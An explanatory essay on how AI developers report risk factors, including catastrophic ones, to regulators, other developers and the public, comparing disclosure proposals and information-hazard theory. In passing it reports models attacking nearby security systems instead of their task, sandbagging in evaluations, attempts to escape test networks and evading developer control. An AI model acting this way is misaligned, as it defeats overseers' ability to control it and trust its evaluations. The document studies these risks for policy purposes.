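# Reporting AI risk factors, including catastrophic ones, to regulators and the public

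## What an AI risk factor is and who might be told about it

AI risk reporting is the practice of telling regulators, the public and others about features of an AI system that could lead to serious harm. The reporting organisation is usually the company that trained the system, or one that uses it. Companies began doing this voluntarily, and California and the European Union now require some of it by law. The argument for reporting is that people cannot prepare for a danger they have not heard of, but a good description of how a system could do damage may also help somebody who wants to do that damage. Much of the debate is therefore about which kinds of report give people knowledge they can use, and how much those reports weaken security.

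One example of such a report is from September 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its new model, Astra, had reached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI calls "Critical". With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test, it built an attack that took effect when a web browser opened a file, escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer underneath. OpenAI was reporting a risk factor, Astra's ability to do harm, rather than any harm it had done.

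### Risk factors, capabilities, hazards and incidents

A risk factor is a feature of an AI system, its use or its developer that makes harm more likely or more severe, whether or not harm has occurred. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, gives the example of a chemical plant, where the risk from an explosion is greater if the plant is in a densely populated area. The neighbours are a risk factor because more people could be hurt, even though their presence doesn't make an explosion more likely. Similarly, Astra's skill makes a break-in more likely, and a hospital's lack of a paper backup makes the break-in more harmful.

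Risk factors include what a model tends to do as well as its capabilities, meaning what it can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had three OpenAI models attack a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Sol is much the safer model by capability, but it showed a worse tendency in a different kind of test. OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking exercises and left tempting targets in the surrounding security systems, to see whether a model would attack those instead of doing its task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked them in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

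AISI ran its tests with the models' cyber safeguards off, so the results measure what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers to consider a model's propensities (what it tends to do) and affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do) as well as its capabilities. Skill at intrusion, a tendency to ignore limits and an open internet connection are all risk factors, so someone who hears only about the skill cannot judge the danger.

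An incident, by contrast, is something that has happened. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event or circumstance in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm to health, the running of critical infrastructure, people's rights, property, communities or the environment. If a criminal used Astra to shut down a hospital's computers, that would be an incident. A hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards. A near miss might be a model that tries to get out of its test network but is stopped by a monitor. They also count risks that have produced no event, including elements of a system's design and training.

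The OECD's "hazard" thus covers both near misses and risk factors, which makes reporting rules harder to write. A near miss happens on a particular date, so a rule can set a deadline that runs from the day the developer discovers it, but a risk factor usually has no such date. OpenAI first said that Astra might reach the Critical level and later, with more evidence, that it had, so somebody had to decide how much evidence was enough. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats the degree to which a risk has materialised as one of seven basic choices in designing any reporting system. Others include who submits reports and who receives them.

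### What makes a risk factor catastrophic

A catastrophic-risk factor is one that could contribute to severe, society-wide harm, such as many deaths or the failure of critical infrastructure. A definition can make this precise either by listing the features to look for or by setting a numerical threshold.

Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, took the first approach. They were writing for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was then drafting voluntary guidance on AI risk. They borrowed the institute's existing scale for rating the impact of threats to computer systems, which runs from "very low" to "very high", and added to its "high" category a set of factors that could have severe or catastrophic consequences for society:

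- correlated failures across high-stakes services such as critical infrastructure, where many systems go wrong together;
- other systemic effects that accumulate or compound across a society;
- correlated bias across a large part of a population, which they give as an instance of a systemic effect;
- many high-impact uses or misuses beyond the one the developer intended;
- large harms from mis-specified goals, as when a system pursues a crude short-term measure in place of the outcome people wanted.

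The entry on systemic effects covers small harms that can add up and small yearly risks that accumulate. For example, a 2% yearly chance of disaster becomes about a one-in-three chance over twenty years. The entry also covers harms that appear only after release, when people put the system to new uses, and harms that need a second failure to set them off. A test of one model on one day is unlikely to reveal any of these.

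California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) became law in September 2025. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The harm must also come about in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it acts with no meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in similar form and from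 lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

Most of the 2022 list falls outside this definition.

| Factor in the 2022 list | Example | Position under California's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated failures | Hospitals across a country rely on one model, and it gives them all the same wrong dose | Outside, even with hundreds of deaths, because the model neither attacks anyone, helps with a weapon nor evades control |
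| Accumulating or compounding effects | Small errors in public services add up over years | Outside: there is no single incident |
| Correlated bias | One hiring model turns away the same group everywhere | Outside: no deaths, injuries or property damage |
| Many high-impact uses | A general-purpose model turns out to be an expert hacker | Inside, if it attacks without human oversight and the damage is large enough |
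| Mis-specified goals | A trading agent told to maximise profit steals to do so | Inside only if the model acts unsupervised or evades control, and the damage is large enough |

The clause about human oversight matters for a model like Astra. OpenAI describes severe harm arising either from a malicious person using the model or from the model taking unauthorised action on its own. The second case clearly fits California's wording. An attack in which a gang steered the model step by step through a power company's network might not, because humans would be supervising it. A court could read the clause differently, but as written it leaves a gap in the most familiar scenario, malicious use.

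The 2022 list has gaps too. It has no separate entry for a model that escapes its developer's control, which California includes explicitly. It refers to "many" high-impact uses, so a model with a single terrible one, such as help with a biological weapon, fits it poorly. It also has no threshold, so two honest developers could disagree about whether the same model belongs. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), by Berkeley researchers, fills some of these gaps with a longer list that adds the ability to manipulate or deceive people, goal-directed action, a model's awareness of whether it is in a test, and disruption of the labour market, but it still sets no threshold. A list seems better suited to finding dangers, while a law that can fine a company needs a threshold for when the duty begins.

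### Why developers know more than outsiders, and how little that can be

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed review of the evidence, developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose during development and how the model did on internal tests, but they keep much of this to themselves, sometimes for good commercial or security reasons. The leading companies also have internal models more capable than any they sell. Outsiders cannot get this information by building their own copy, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, a figure that has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020.

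OpenAI worried that its standard hacking test had leaked into Astra's training data, so it built a private test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two more flaws that nobody had known about. A regulator probably could not have learned this unless OpenAI chose to disclose it.

But the developer's advantage is greatest for capabilities and much smaller for correlated failures, which depend on where other people have installed the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers, like regulators, find it difficult to track all the applications that rely on one system. A hospital or an electricity company knows which of its own systems it has connected to a model, so users of AI have at least as much to report about correlated failures as developers do.

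Experience also provides little evidence about the risk of rare disasters. Suppose the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe is either 1 in 20 a year or 1 in 1,000. Ten years would pass without one about 60% of the time at the higher risk and 99% at the lower, so a decade without a catastrophe barely helps to distinguish the two, although one risk is fifty times the other. And no model provides a decade of evidence. AISI was publishing results on Astra's successor three months after OpenAI's announcement.

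There is no track record to count from, so estimates rest on expert judgement and on models of how a disaster might unfold. Developers' thresholds reflect this and, unlike those in nuclear power or aviation, typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk. OpenAI's Critical level, for example, refers to the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", without giving a probability of harm. Barrett and colleagues advised organisations not to ignore a scenario just because they cannot yet measure its likelihood or consequences. That seems right, but it leaves the reader of a report with a judgement that is difficult to check.

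If a developer publishes nothing about biological weapons, it may have looked hard and found no danger, never looked, or found something and kept quiet. Even a test that finds no danger is ambiguous, because researchers have seen models underperform in evaluations, a pattern known as sandbagging. One remedy is for developers to say what they do not know. Barrett and colleagues wanted developers to mention a possible severe risk even if all they could say was that it needed more research. In 2025 several developers did something similar when they announced that they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a danger threshold, and tightened their safeguards as a precaution.

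### Who can use a report, and in what form it reaches them

Regulators can ask for the evidence behind a claim and, where the law allows, demand changes. They can also receive details in confidence, as California's emergency services office does with developers' assessments of models in internal use. Other public bodies can turn a finding into advice that a hospital, for example, can follow without knowing how a model broke into a system. After AISI's results came out, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

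The public includes researchers and journalists who can hold a company to its promises, and voters who can press for new rules. It also includes attackers, who can read anything published for the others.

Other developers can test their own models for the same problem, which is worth doing because separately built models sometimes share weaknesses. They are also competitors, so a company that warns them may reveal information that helps them compete.

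Customers, mainly businesses that build products on a model, can limit what the model has access to, keep a person in the loop or buy a different product. They often cannot test for severe risks themselves, and the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* recommends that developers give them the risk information they could not work out alone.

Investors can sell their shares or question the board. They have some reason to care about harm to society, because it can lead to lawsuits against the company and lost sales. But shareholders can lose only their stake, so a disaster that causes damage worth a hundred times the company's value costs them no more than one that just bankrupts it.

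Four kinds of document carry most of this information:

- A system card accompanies a model and describes its tests, capabilities, limits and safeguards; shorter ones go by the name of model cards.
- A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it assesses severe risks and what it will do about them.
- A risk report is a developer's periodic assessment of the severe risks from all its models together, including those that only its own staff use.
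- An incident report is an account of an event that caused harm or could have done so.

OpenAI's announcement about Astra drew on two of these, though it was none of them itself. It applied a threshold from the company's safety framework and left the details of the testing to a system card due at launch. OpenAI was disclosing the two unknown flaws to the people who maintain the affected software, and in the announcement it said only that the flaws existed. Giving different audiences different amounts of detail about the same risk is called tiered disclosure.

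## Proposals for what organisations should disclose

Four years before OpenAI partially described Astra's two discoveries, Barrett and colleagues recommended a similar approach, in which an organisation describes possible misuse in general terms and leaves out any non-obvious detail that would help an adversary. Later authors have built on that idea, but they disagree about who should receive the missing detail, when a developer should report, and how to describe a risk that nobody can measure well.

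### Which harms to report, and in how much detail

Barrett and colleagues wrote their guidance for any organisation that develops or uses AI, whether a hospital or OpenAI. The organisation starts with the uses it intends for the system. It then adds other uses and misuses it has identified, along with risks the underlying model poses however people use it. Without this second step, a company that sold a model as a coding assistant could report the risk of bad code but omit the risk that people would use the model for hacking.

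The proposal groups harms by who bears them. An organisation should disclose harm to itself, such as lost trust, low morale or legal costs, mainly to insiders. It should tell both insiders and outsiders about harm to other organisations, individuals, vulnerable groups and society. Harm to society includes damage to critical infrastructure, national security, democratic institutions and the environment, as well as catastrophic-risk factors such as correlated failures. The organisation should disclose all of this by the time of deployment, or earlier where appropriate. If an incident happens later, it should describe the incident using as many of the AI Incident Database's standard fields as possible. The database is a public collection of AI harms, and its fields include the severity and type of harm.

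What a report should disclose depends largely on what counts as "non-obvious". A report can mention that a model with Astra's skills could attack a hospital, since anyone can guess that, but it should leave out which weakness in which product the model would use, which nobody can guess. Cases in between are harder. For example, a test result showing that a model is much better at attacking one kind of system than another would help defenders decide what to protect first, but it would also help attackers decide where to start. Barrett and colleagues don't settle such cases. They refer readers to a set of questions from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, about what researchers should publish.

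The phrase "as appropriate" qualifies most of these instructions. The authors wanted guidance that many kinds of organisation could use for the next ten years without unreasonable cost, and they set aside topics for which they could not quickly draft guidance that met these criteria. The disadvantage is that a company can follow the guidance faithfully and still report very little.

The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, by the same four authors and four colleagues, went further. It was written mainly for developers of the largest models, and it made reporting risk factors one of nine minimum steps. It named regulators, users, affected communities and businesses that build on a model as possible audiences. Developers were to revisit all nine steps at each major decision to go ahead with development or deployment. The guidance also applied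 to models that only a developer's own staff would use, so a developer could no longer put off reporting by delaying a release.

They also changed the rule on sensitive detail. A developer can responsibly omit details of security vulnerabilities from public documents, especially if auditors or an organisation set up to share security information can see them. This seems a real improvement on the 2022 rule, under which readers could not tell whether a developer had left something out for security or for convenience. An auditor who has seen the omitted details can at least tell them which it was. They also recommend that developers record which safeguards they considered and why they chose the ones they used.

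All of this remains voluntary. In *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?*, published by Tech Policy Press, the Berkeley team argued that developers of general-purpose models should be required to follow such standards, and that regulators need the authority and money to enforce them.

### Sending different details to different recipients

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, worked out the most detailed plan for tiered disclosure. They were responding partly to a gap in the existing incident databases, which recorded tangible harms but not near misses, vulnerabilities or risks that developers expected. (The Berkeley advice to share near misses through such databases runs into the same gap.) They divide what a frontier developer knows into three bundles:

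- Development and deployment: the model's architecture, training data and computing power, upcoming training runs, and the ways people use the model. Only governments receive this.
- Risks and harms: the results of safety tests, incidents, near misses and evidence of dangerous capabilities. Governments, other participating developers and independent experts receive this.
- Mitigations: technical safeguards, security standards, staff screening and internal reviews, including occasions when these failed. The recipients are the same as for risks and harms.

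Kolt and colleagues propose a role for each recipient of a report. A government body consults its own specialists, asks the developer for more information, runs or requests further tests, and recommends changes to regulatory standards. Other developers test their current models for the newly reported risk and update their safeguards. Independent experts from universities and civil society advise both the government body and the other developers. So the reporting developer can probably leave out an item if no recipient would do anything differently after reading it.

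Under the plan, developers would disclose information to outside experts, who must be able to keep secrets, rather than to the public. That suits a finding about biological weapons, but it leaves voters and journalists dependent on whatever the developer chooses to publish separately. The plan also omits organisations that only use AI, so governments would learn little about correlated failures.

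Other developers receive reports only if they contribute their own. Kolt and colleagues argue that this reciprocity gives companies a reason to join and stops others from benefiting without taking part. But the careless developers that most need a warning may never get one. When a risk is serious, the public would be safer if every developer heard about it, whether or not they had contributed.

The division into tiers also protects commercial secrets more than it contains dangerous knowledge. In the authors' example list for cybersecurity, only governments learn where the data centres are and what weaknesses are known in the developer's own software. Evidence that a model can discover and exploit new flaws also goes to competitors and independent experts. Competitors need to look for the same ability in their own models, but sharing this evidence means that the most worrying findings circulate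 most widely. The authors suggest that a developer could restrict some of these findings even within government, for example by giving evidence of a dangerous capability to only some agencies.

The bundles also overlap. A technique that makes a model follow instructions reliably is a safeguard, so competitors would receive it, but it is also commercial information because it makes the model more useful. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge the problem and offer examples rather than a precise boundary.

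The proposals do not specify when organisations should report. A rule could require a report a fixed number of days before or after deployment, or when a model crosses a threshold of capability or risk. A deadline tied to deployment is easier to enforce, but a company might use a powerful model internally for months before the report is due. A threshold avoids this delay but leads to disputes over whether the model has crossed it.

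Kolt and colleagues describe two ways to implement the plan. In the voluntary approach, developers commit to it together, perhaps paying a deposit that is returned in stages as long as they take part in good faith. In the mandatory approach, the law penalises negligent or deliberate misreporting, approved auditors help detect it, and governments receive funding to build the expertise they need. They hoped to build on President Biden's 2023 order, which required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations but lasted only until January 2025.

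### Making reports comparable

Regulators will want to compare reports from different developers. In *AI Risk Profiles*, Sherman and Eisenberg (2023) proposed a standard template for describing AI risks, to be filled in before deployment and updated as experience accumulates. It is meant mainly for companies choosing AI products and for regulators who know something about AI. Sherman and Eisenberg thought model cards served these readers badly because they are written for fairly technical people and have no standard way of describing risk.

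The template's nine categories of risk are abuse and misuse; compliance with the law; environmental and societal impact; explainability and transparency; fairness and bias; long-term and existential risk; performance and robustness; privacy; and security. A profile opens with a summary and a description of the system. A table then records whether each category of risk applies and whether the developer offers any mitigation. Longer discussions of particular scenarios follow, along with test results and a check against eight standards and laws.

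Sherman and Eisenberg profiled five products, including GitHub Copilot and Anthropic's Claude, using only public information. They argue that a developer profiling itself may omit facts that damage its reputation, and would find it particularly hard to judge its own transparency. But an outsider doesn't have the developer's internal test results. A profile can at least record where each piece of information came from and why other information is missing.

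The yes-or-no table is the weakest part for catastrophic risks. Astra and a chatbot that sometimes helps with a fraudulent email would both get a "yes" for misuse. The paper acknowledges that the table implicitly gives every risk the same weight, but its concern is that a remote danger could then look as important as biased hiring. It considers numerical scores, but without data on actual harm, a score would mostly reflect the opinions of whoever assigned it. The paper prefers the cruder yes-or-no format because it is more conservative.

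Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, want standard figures for a different set of readers: investors, insurers and corporate buyers. A company might publish how much computing power it spends each quarter on training, safety work and running its models, and how often it tests them against attack. The authors' argument rests on a simple formula for what an investment is worth to someone who dislikes uncertainty:

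RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is how widely the return could vary, and λ is how much the investor minds that variation. If a project has an expected return of $100 million and a standard deviation of $40 million, it is worth $80 million to an investor with a λ of 0.5 and $40 million to one with a λ of 1.5. Tomei and colleagues suggest that a lack of information distorts λ. In their model λ = λ₀e^(sI), where I is how much less the investor knows than the company, λ₀ is the investor's attitude when fully informed, and s can be positive or negative. Poorly informed investors may therefore be too cautious or take too much risk, and disclosure moves λ back towards λ₀.

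This is a reasonable case for disclosure to investors, but it is of limited use for catastrophic risks. As the authors note, E(X) is a private return and excludes harm to other people unless it is explicitly added. Even a perfectly informed investor could therefore fund a project whose risks fall mostly on others.

### Saying how much risk is acceptable

In their annual reports, companies listed in the United States already describe the risks they face. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI developers also cover the risks their products pose to society. Developers would also describe who is responsible for risk inside the company, and report incidents separately to regulators or an industry body.

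The contents of the new part of the annual report would depend on the rest of the framework, which starts with a risk tolerance, a level of risk that the developer commits not to exceed. The developer would preferably express this as a probability multiplied by a severity. Where severity is hard to measure, the developer can describe a harmful scenario and set a limit on its probability. One of the framework's examples is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

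The developer then picks a measurable proxy for the danger, such as a test score, and a proxy for the strength of its safeguards. In a hypothetical example, once a model scores 60% on the hacking benchmark Cybench, the developer must maintain a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. Any two of the test score, the required safeguards and the risk tolerance determine the third. If the developer can't meet the required safeguards, it must stop development until it can.

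Stating a risk tolerance as a number lets readers dispute it. A tolerance of 10% a year, for example, means accepting about a 65% chance that the harm will happen at least once in ten years. The US aviation regulator, by comparison, accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in roughly 114,000 years of continuous flying. Campos and colleagues think that regulators should set the tolerance for AI through a democratic process, as they do in aviation, and that developers should publish their own until then.

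Nobody can yet say with much confidence how much economic damage to expect from a model that scores 60% on Cybench. Campos and colleagues propose asking experts to estimate the probability of each step in a scenario, but they admit that linking capabilities to risks this way remains difficult. A developer might publish "below 1%" when its experts' guesses ranged from 0.1% to 10%. The number would be more useful if the developer also published the range and the reasoning.

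An annual report is also slow. A developer could test, release and replace a model between one report and the next.

### Reporting on models before the public can use them

Two proposals from April 2026 deal with models that developers use internally, often to automate AI research. In one, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) sort the relevant information into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. They weigh the benefits and dangers of disclosing each, and intend the result to inform both public documents and private reports to regulators.

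Delaney and Maheshwari (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, propose that a developer write a risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report should argue why this use is safe. They consider two threats, an AI that misbehaves on its own and a malicious insider, and examine the means, motive and opportunity for each. For a misbehaving AI, Astra's hacking skill is a means, any tendency to attack systems outside its task is a motive, and a connection to the company's network is an opportunity.

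The main proposals compare as follows.

| Proposal | Content | Recipients | Timing | Treatment of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues | Harms by type, catastrophic-risk factors, misuse in outline | Insiders and outsiders | By deployment, or earlier | Mention a possible severe risk even if it only needs more research |
| *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* | The same, plus near misses and reasons for choosing safeguards | Regulators, users, customers and affected communities; auditors for sensitive detail | At each major decision to proceed | Keep track of important risks that nobody can yet measure |
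| Kolt and colleagues | Development, risks and mitigations | Governments for everything; participating developers and experts for risks and mitigations | Open: a date or a threshold | Share test results, so that recipients can question them or run more tests |
| Sherman and Eisenberg | Nine risk categories, mitigations, tests, legal compliance | Corporate buyers and regulators | Before deployment, with updates | Yes or no for each category, with sources and gaps |
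| Campos and colleagues | Risks to society, governance, incidents | The public and regulators; industry bodies for incidents | Yearly, plus incidents | Probability and severity against a stated limit |
| Delaney and Maheshwari | Means, motive and opportunity in internal use | Mainly regulators | When a much more capable or riskier model enters internal use | Describe the remaining risk and argue that use is safe |

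The different timings for reports are compatible, because a company's risk tolerance and chain of responsibility change slowly enough for a yearly report, while a jump in hacking ability needs a separate one. The treatments of uncertainty are harder to reconcile, because a yes-or-no table omits most of what a probability is meant to convey.

### One test result written for three readers

OpenAI could have written each audience a different account of the private test in which Astra found the two unknown flaws. The wording of these versions is invented, as are the attachments and offers of further help.

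For the public:

> We tested Astra on 20 recently disclosed security flaws. During the test, it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. We are telling the maintainers of the affected software and will name the software once they have released a fix. We designed and ran this test ourselves, and it does not measure how often the model would succeed against systems in everyday use. The regulator has the full results. We recommend that anyone running an important service install security updates quickly.

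For a regulator:

> During a test on 20 recently disclosed flaws, Astra found and used two others that were previously unknown. Annex A gives the result of every exercise, the number of attempts, the cost, the tools available to the model and any help from our staff. Annex B describes how we trained the model, who can use it now and when we plan to release it. Annex C covers our safeguards and their known failures. We have sent the names of the affected products separately to the national cybersecurity agency. Your inspectors can examine the test records at our offices. We expect the model could find more flaws of this kind, but we do not know how many. Annex D lists the tests that would help us find out.

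For other developers:

> During a test on 20 recently disclosed flaws, our model also found and used two that we had not included. We recommend checking your own test records for successes that the exercise does not explain. We also recommend assuming that the software around a test contains real flaws, and isolating it accordingly. We built a private test because the standard one may have leaked into our training data, and we suggest checking your data for the same problem. We can share our scoring method and the checks we now run on test records.

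| Detail | Public | Regulator | Other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model found two unknown flaws | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Names of the affected software | Drops until there is a fix | Sends to the cybersecurity agency only | Drops |
| Instructions for the attack | Drops | Drops | Drops |
| Full test results | Drops, but mentions the main limitation | Keeps | Drops, but offers the scoring method |
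| Training, current users and release plans | Drops | Keeps | Drops |
| What the reader should do | Install updates | Inspect, and consider further tests | Check their own models and tests |

The public version leaves out the most information. Readers can't check the claim, but they learn who can, as the Berkeley paper requires when information is left out. This version also includes a warning against reading too much into the result. It still reveals to attackers that a model with this ability exists, which is harmful if they can act on the news faster than defenders.

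The regulator's version would do the most damage if stolen. If the product names go to a separate agency, a thief would have to break into two places, and if the test records stay at the company's offices, neither agency has to protect them. The software's maintainers need enough technical detail to fix it, but a regulator can judge whether the finding is sound without having a working attack.

The version for other developers includes the lesson but leaves out commercial information. Kolt and colleagues recommend this approach for safety incidents, with reports that describe the hazardous use but not the model's architecture, training methods, computing power or data. Tiering reduces but does not remove the danger that a competitor will use the advice to build a better hacking test and then train a model that is better at hacking.

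### Objections and the authors' replies

One objection is that reporting would burden developers. Barrett and colleagues included a measure in their guidance only if it would not be unreasonably costly. The later Berkeley document puts most of the work on the few developers of very large models and predicts minimal costs for businesses that build on them. Campos and colleagues propose doing most of the analysis before the final training run, when it is less likely to delay a release, and Delaney and Maheshwari designed one report to satisfy three sets of rules. These arguments describe how to limit or share the burden but do not measure it. Still, a company that can afford to train a leading model is unlikely to be deterred by the cost of writing a report. Money may be less scarce than the time of the people who understand the tests, since they would also be running the next round.

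Boilerplate is a more serious problem, and it isn't among the eight obstacles that Kolt and colleagues list. They do discuss inaccurate and incomplete reports, but a company can write "our models may pose cybersecurity risks" every year without saying anything false. Campos and colleagues borrow from annual reports, where such generic warnings are familiar. The numerical tolerance is their best protection against boilerplate, because it is hard to be vague about a figure. Standard metrics like those Tomei and colleagues propose would help for the same reason, though a company could publish its spending on safety work and still hide what the work found.

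A developer may also fear that its report will be used as evidence against it in court. Kolt and colleagues propose a legal safe harbour that would protect companies from liability arising from taking part in the reporting scheme. Protecting companies from being sued merely for reporting a flaw would encourage candour, but extending that protection to claims over harm caused by the flaw would remove a reason to fix it. Reporting can also help a company in court. Barrett and colleagues suggest that judges and insurers may come to treat the use of official risk guidance as part of due care.

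Kolt and colleagues respond to concerns about trade secrets by saying that competitors would never receive the bundle of information about development and deployment. Tomei and colleagues point to drug companies, which protect their formulas but disclose how they run clinical trials, which regulatory milestones they have reached and what remains uncertain. They conclude that AI developers could likewise describe their processes without revealing their algorithms. The comparison works well for test methods and results but less well for the model itself, because a drug company gets a patent in return for publishing its invention, while an AI developer gets no comparable protection for describing how it made a model safer. Some developers will therefore want to keep their best safeguards secret, even though those are the ones other companies most need to copy.

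Companies also worry about their reputations, particularly if their rivals report less. Kolt and colleagues suggest removing the developer's name from reports to competitors and experts, while letting governments see it. They concede that readers may be able to work out the name from the tests described. Readers often could, because there are only a few companies at the frontier. For example, a report in September 2026 of a model with Astra's abilities could have come from only a few of them. The returnable deposit addresses the fear of being the only one to report, but it would have to be large, because a sum that a start-up could afford would matter little to a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

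Kolt and colleagues also suggest that a duty to hand over test results might discourage developers from testing rigorously. A safe harbour would reduce that temptation, but penalties for misreporting would do little, because a company that never ran a test has no result to misreport. Campos and colleagues would give independent third parties enough access and resources to run their own evaluations properly. This would prevent a developer from keeping a danger out of its reports simply by not looking for it.

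## The theory of when publishing a danger helps attackers or defenders

The advice to leave sensitive details out of a public report only works if someone can tell which details are dangerous. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Three of its categories matter most for risk reports. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without specifics. For example, showing that a nuclear bomb is possible makes it more likely that someone else will build one. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to information that is already public. People who want to do harm have many methods to choose from, and a warning about the most dangerous ones shortens their search.

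Leaving the recipe out of a report removes the data hazard but not the other two. OpenAI's announcement about Astra, for example, contained no working attack but still revealed to attackers that such a model existed. Keeping quiet can also backfire, because an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. Bostrom set out to catalogue these harms without weighing them against the benefits of information, so his categories can't settle whether to publish.

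### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) compare how much a publication helps people who would misuse a technology with how much it helps people trying to stop them. They were responding to a debate about GPT-2, an early text generator. In 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics drew on ideas from computer security to argue that attackers would build their own model anyway, that defenders needed to study the threat, and that hiding a weakness is no protection. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version to show that holding it back was futile.

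In Shevlane and Dafoe's account, how much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the information anyway and whether they can use it. The attackers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. A published insight helps capable groups that lacked only the idea, while finished code helps less capable ones.

Models like Astra probably change who is in this zone. Someone with access to a strong hacking model needs less skill to turn a hint into an attack, which makes the hint more dangerous. But they may also be able to find the flaw without the hint, in which case publishing it adds less danger.

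Publishing a danger helps defenders if they didn't already know about it, a fix exists and the fix can spread quickly. Software flaws are well suited to publication because programmers can often write a fix within weeks and send it out automatically. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys, building by building. Publishing nuclear engineering research helps defenders even less, because the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

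Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse often exploits weaknesses that, like flaws in physical locks, are harder to fix than flaws in software. Criminals have used synthetic speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. This worked because people recognise each other by voice, which no software update can change. Automatic detection might help, but it could mean monitoring calls and flagging innocent ones. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does.

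That conclusion applies less well to risk reports. Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about research that can help readers build a system, whereas a risk report usually describes what a system can do without providing the system itself. And when the danger is hacking, much of the defence still consists of patching software.

They also reject a common excuse for publishing, that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They argue that researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a good reply for frontier developers, who are few enough to agree on a rule. It is weaker once a competitor has published, because attackers then have the information whatever the others do.

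### A simple inequality

Let p be the chance of a successful attack in a given year if nobody publishes, a the rise in that chance from publication, and d the share of the expected loss that informed defenders remove. If a successful attack costs L, expected harm is pL without publication and (p + a)(1 − d)L with it. L cancels out, so publication lowers expected harm when:

(p + a)(1 − d) < p

Suppose p = 0.02 and a = 0.005. If defenders remove 30% of the expected loss, the left side is 0.025 × 0.7 = 0.0175, which is less than 0.02, so publication helps. If they remove only 10%, the left side is 0.025 × 0.9 = 0.0225, and publication does harm. The break-even value of d is a/(p + a), which is 20% here.

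The break-even value depends heavily on how likely an attack already is:

| Chance of attack without publication (p) | Rise from publication (a) | Share of loss defenders must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.005 | 2.4% |
| 0.02 | 0.005 | 20% |
| 0.0001 | 0.005 | 98% |

If attackers are already likely to succeed, a small improvement in defence is enough to justify publication. If almost nobody could carry out the attack, as may be true of some engineered diseases, publication is justified only if it lets defenders remove nearly all of the risk. The size of the potential disaster doesn't affect whether publication is justified, but a larger one makes a wrong decision more harmful.

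*Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010) studies a similar trade-off with a more detailed model of a government and a terrorist group. Releasing information about a vulnerable site makes terrorists more likely to learn of it, but can also help people protect it. Release is more likely to be worthwhile if the defensive gain is large and the terrorists probably knew already. Shapiro and Siegel suggest using how easy the weakness is to see as a rough guide to what terrorists know. Anyone can find out that trains carry dangerous chemicals close to the US Capitol, so discussing it gives little away. If airport swabs missed a class of explosives, terrorists would need to do substantial research to discover it, so the government should not disclose it.

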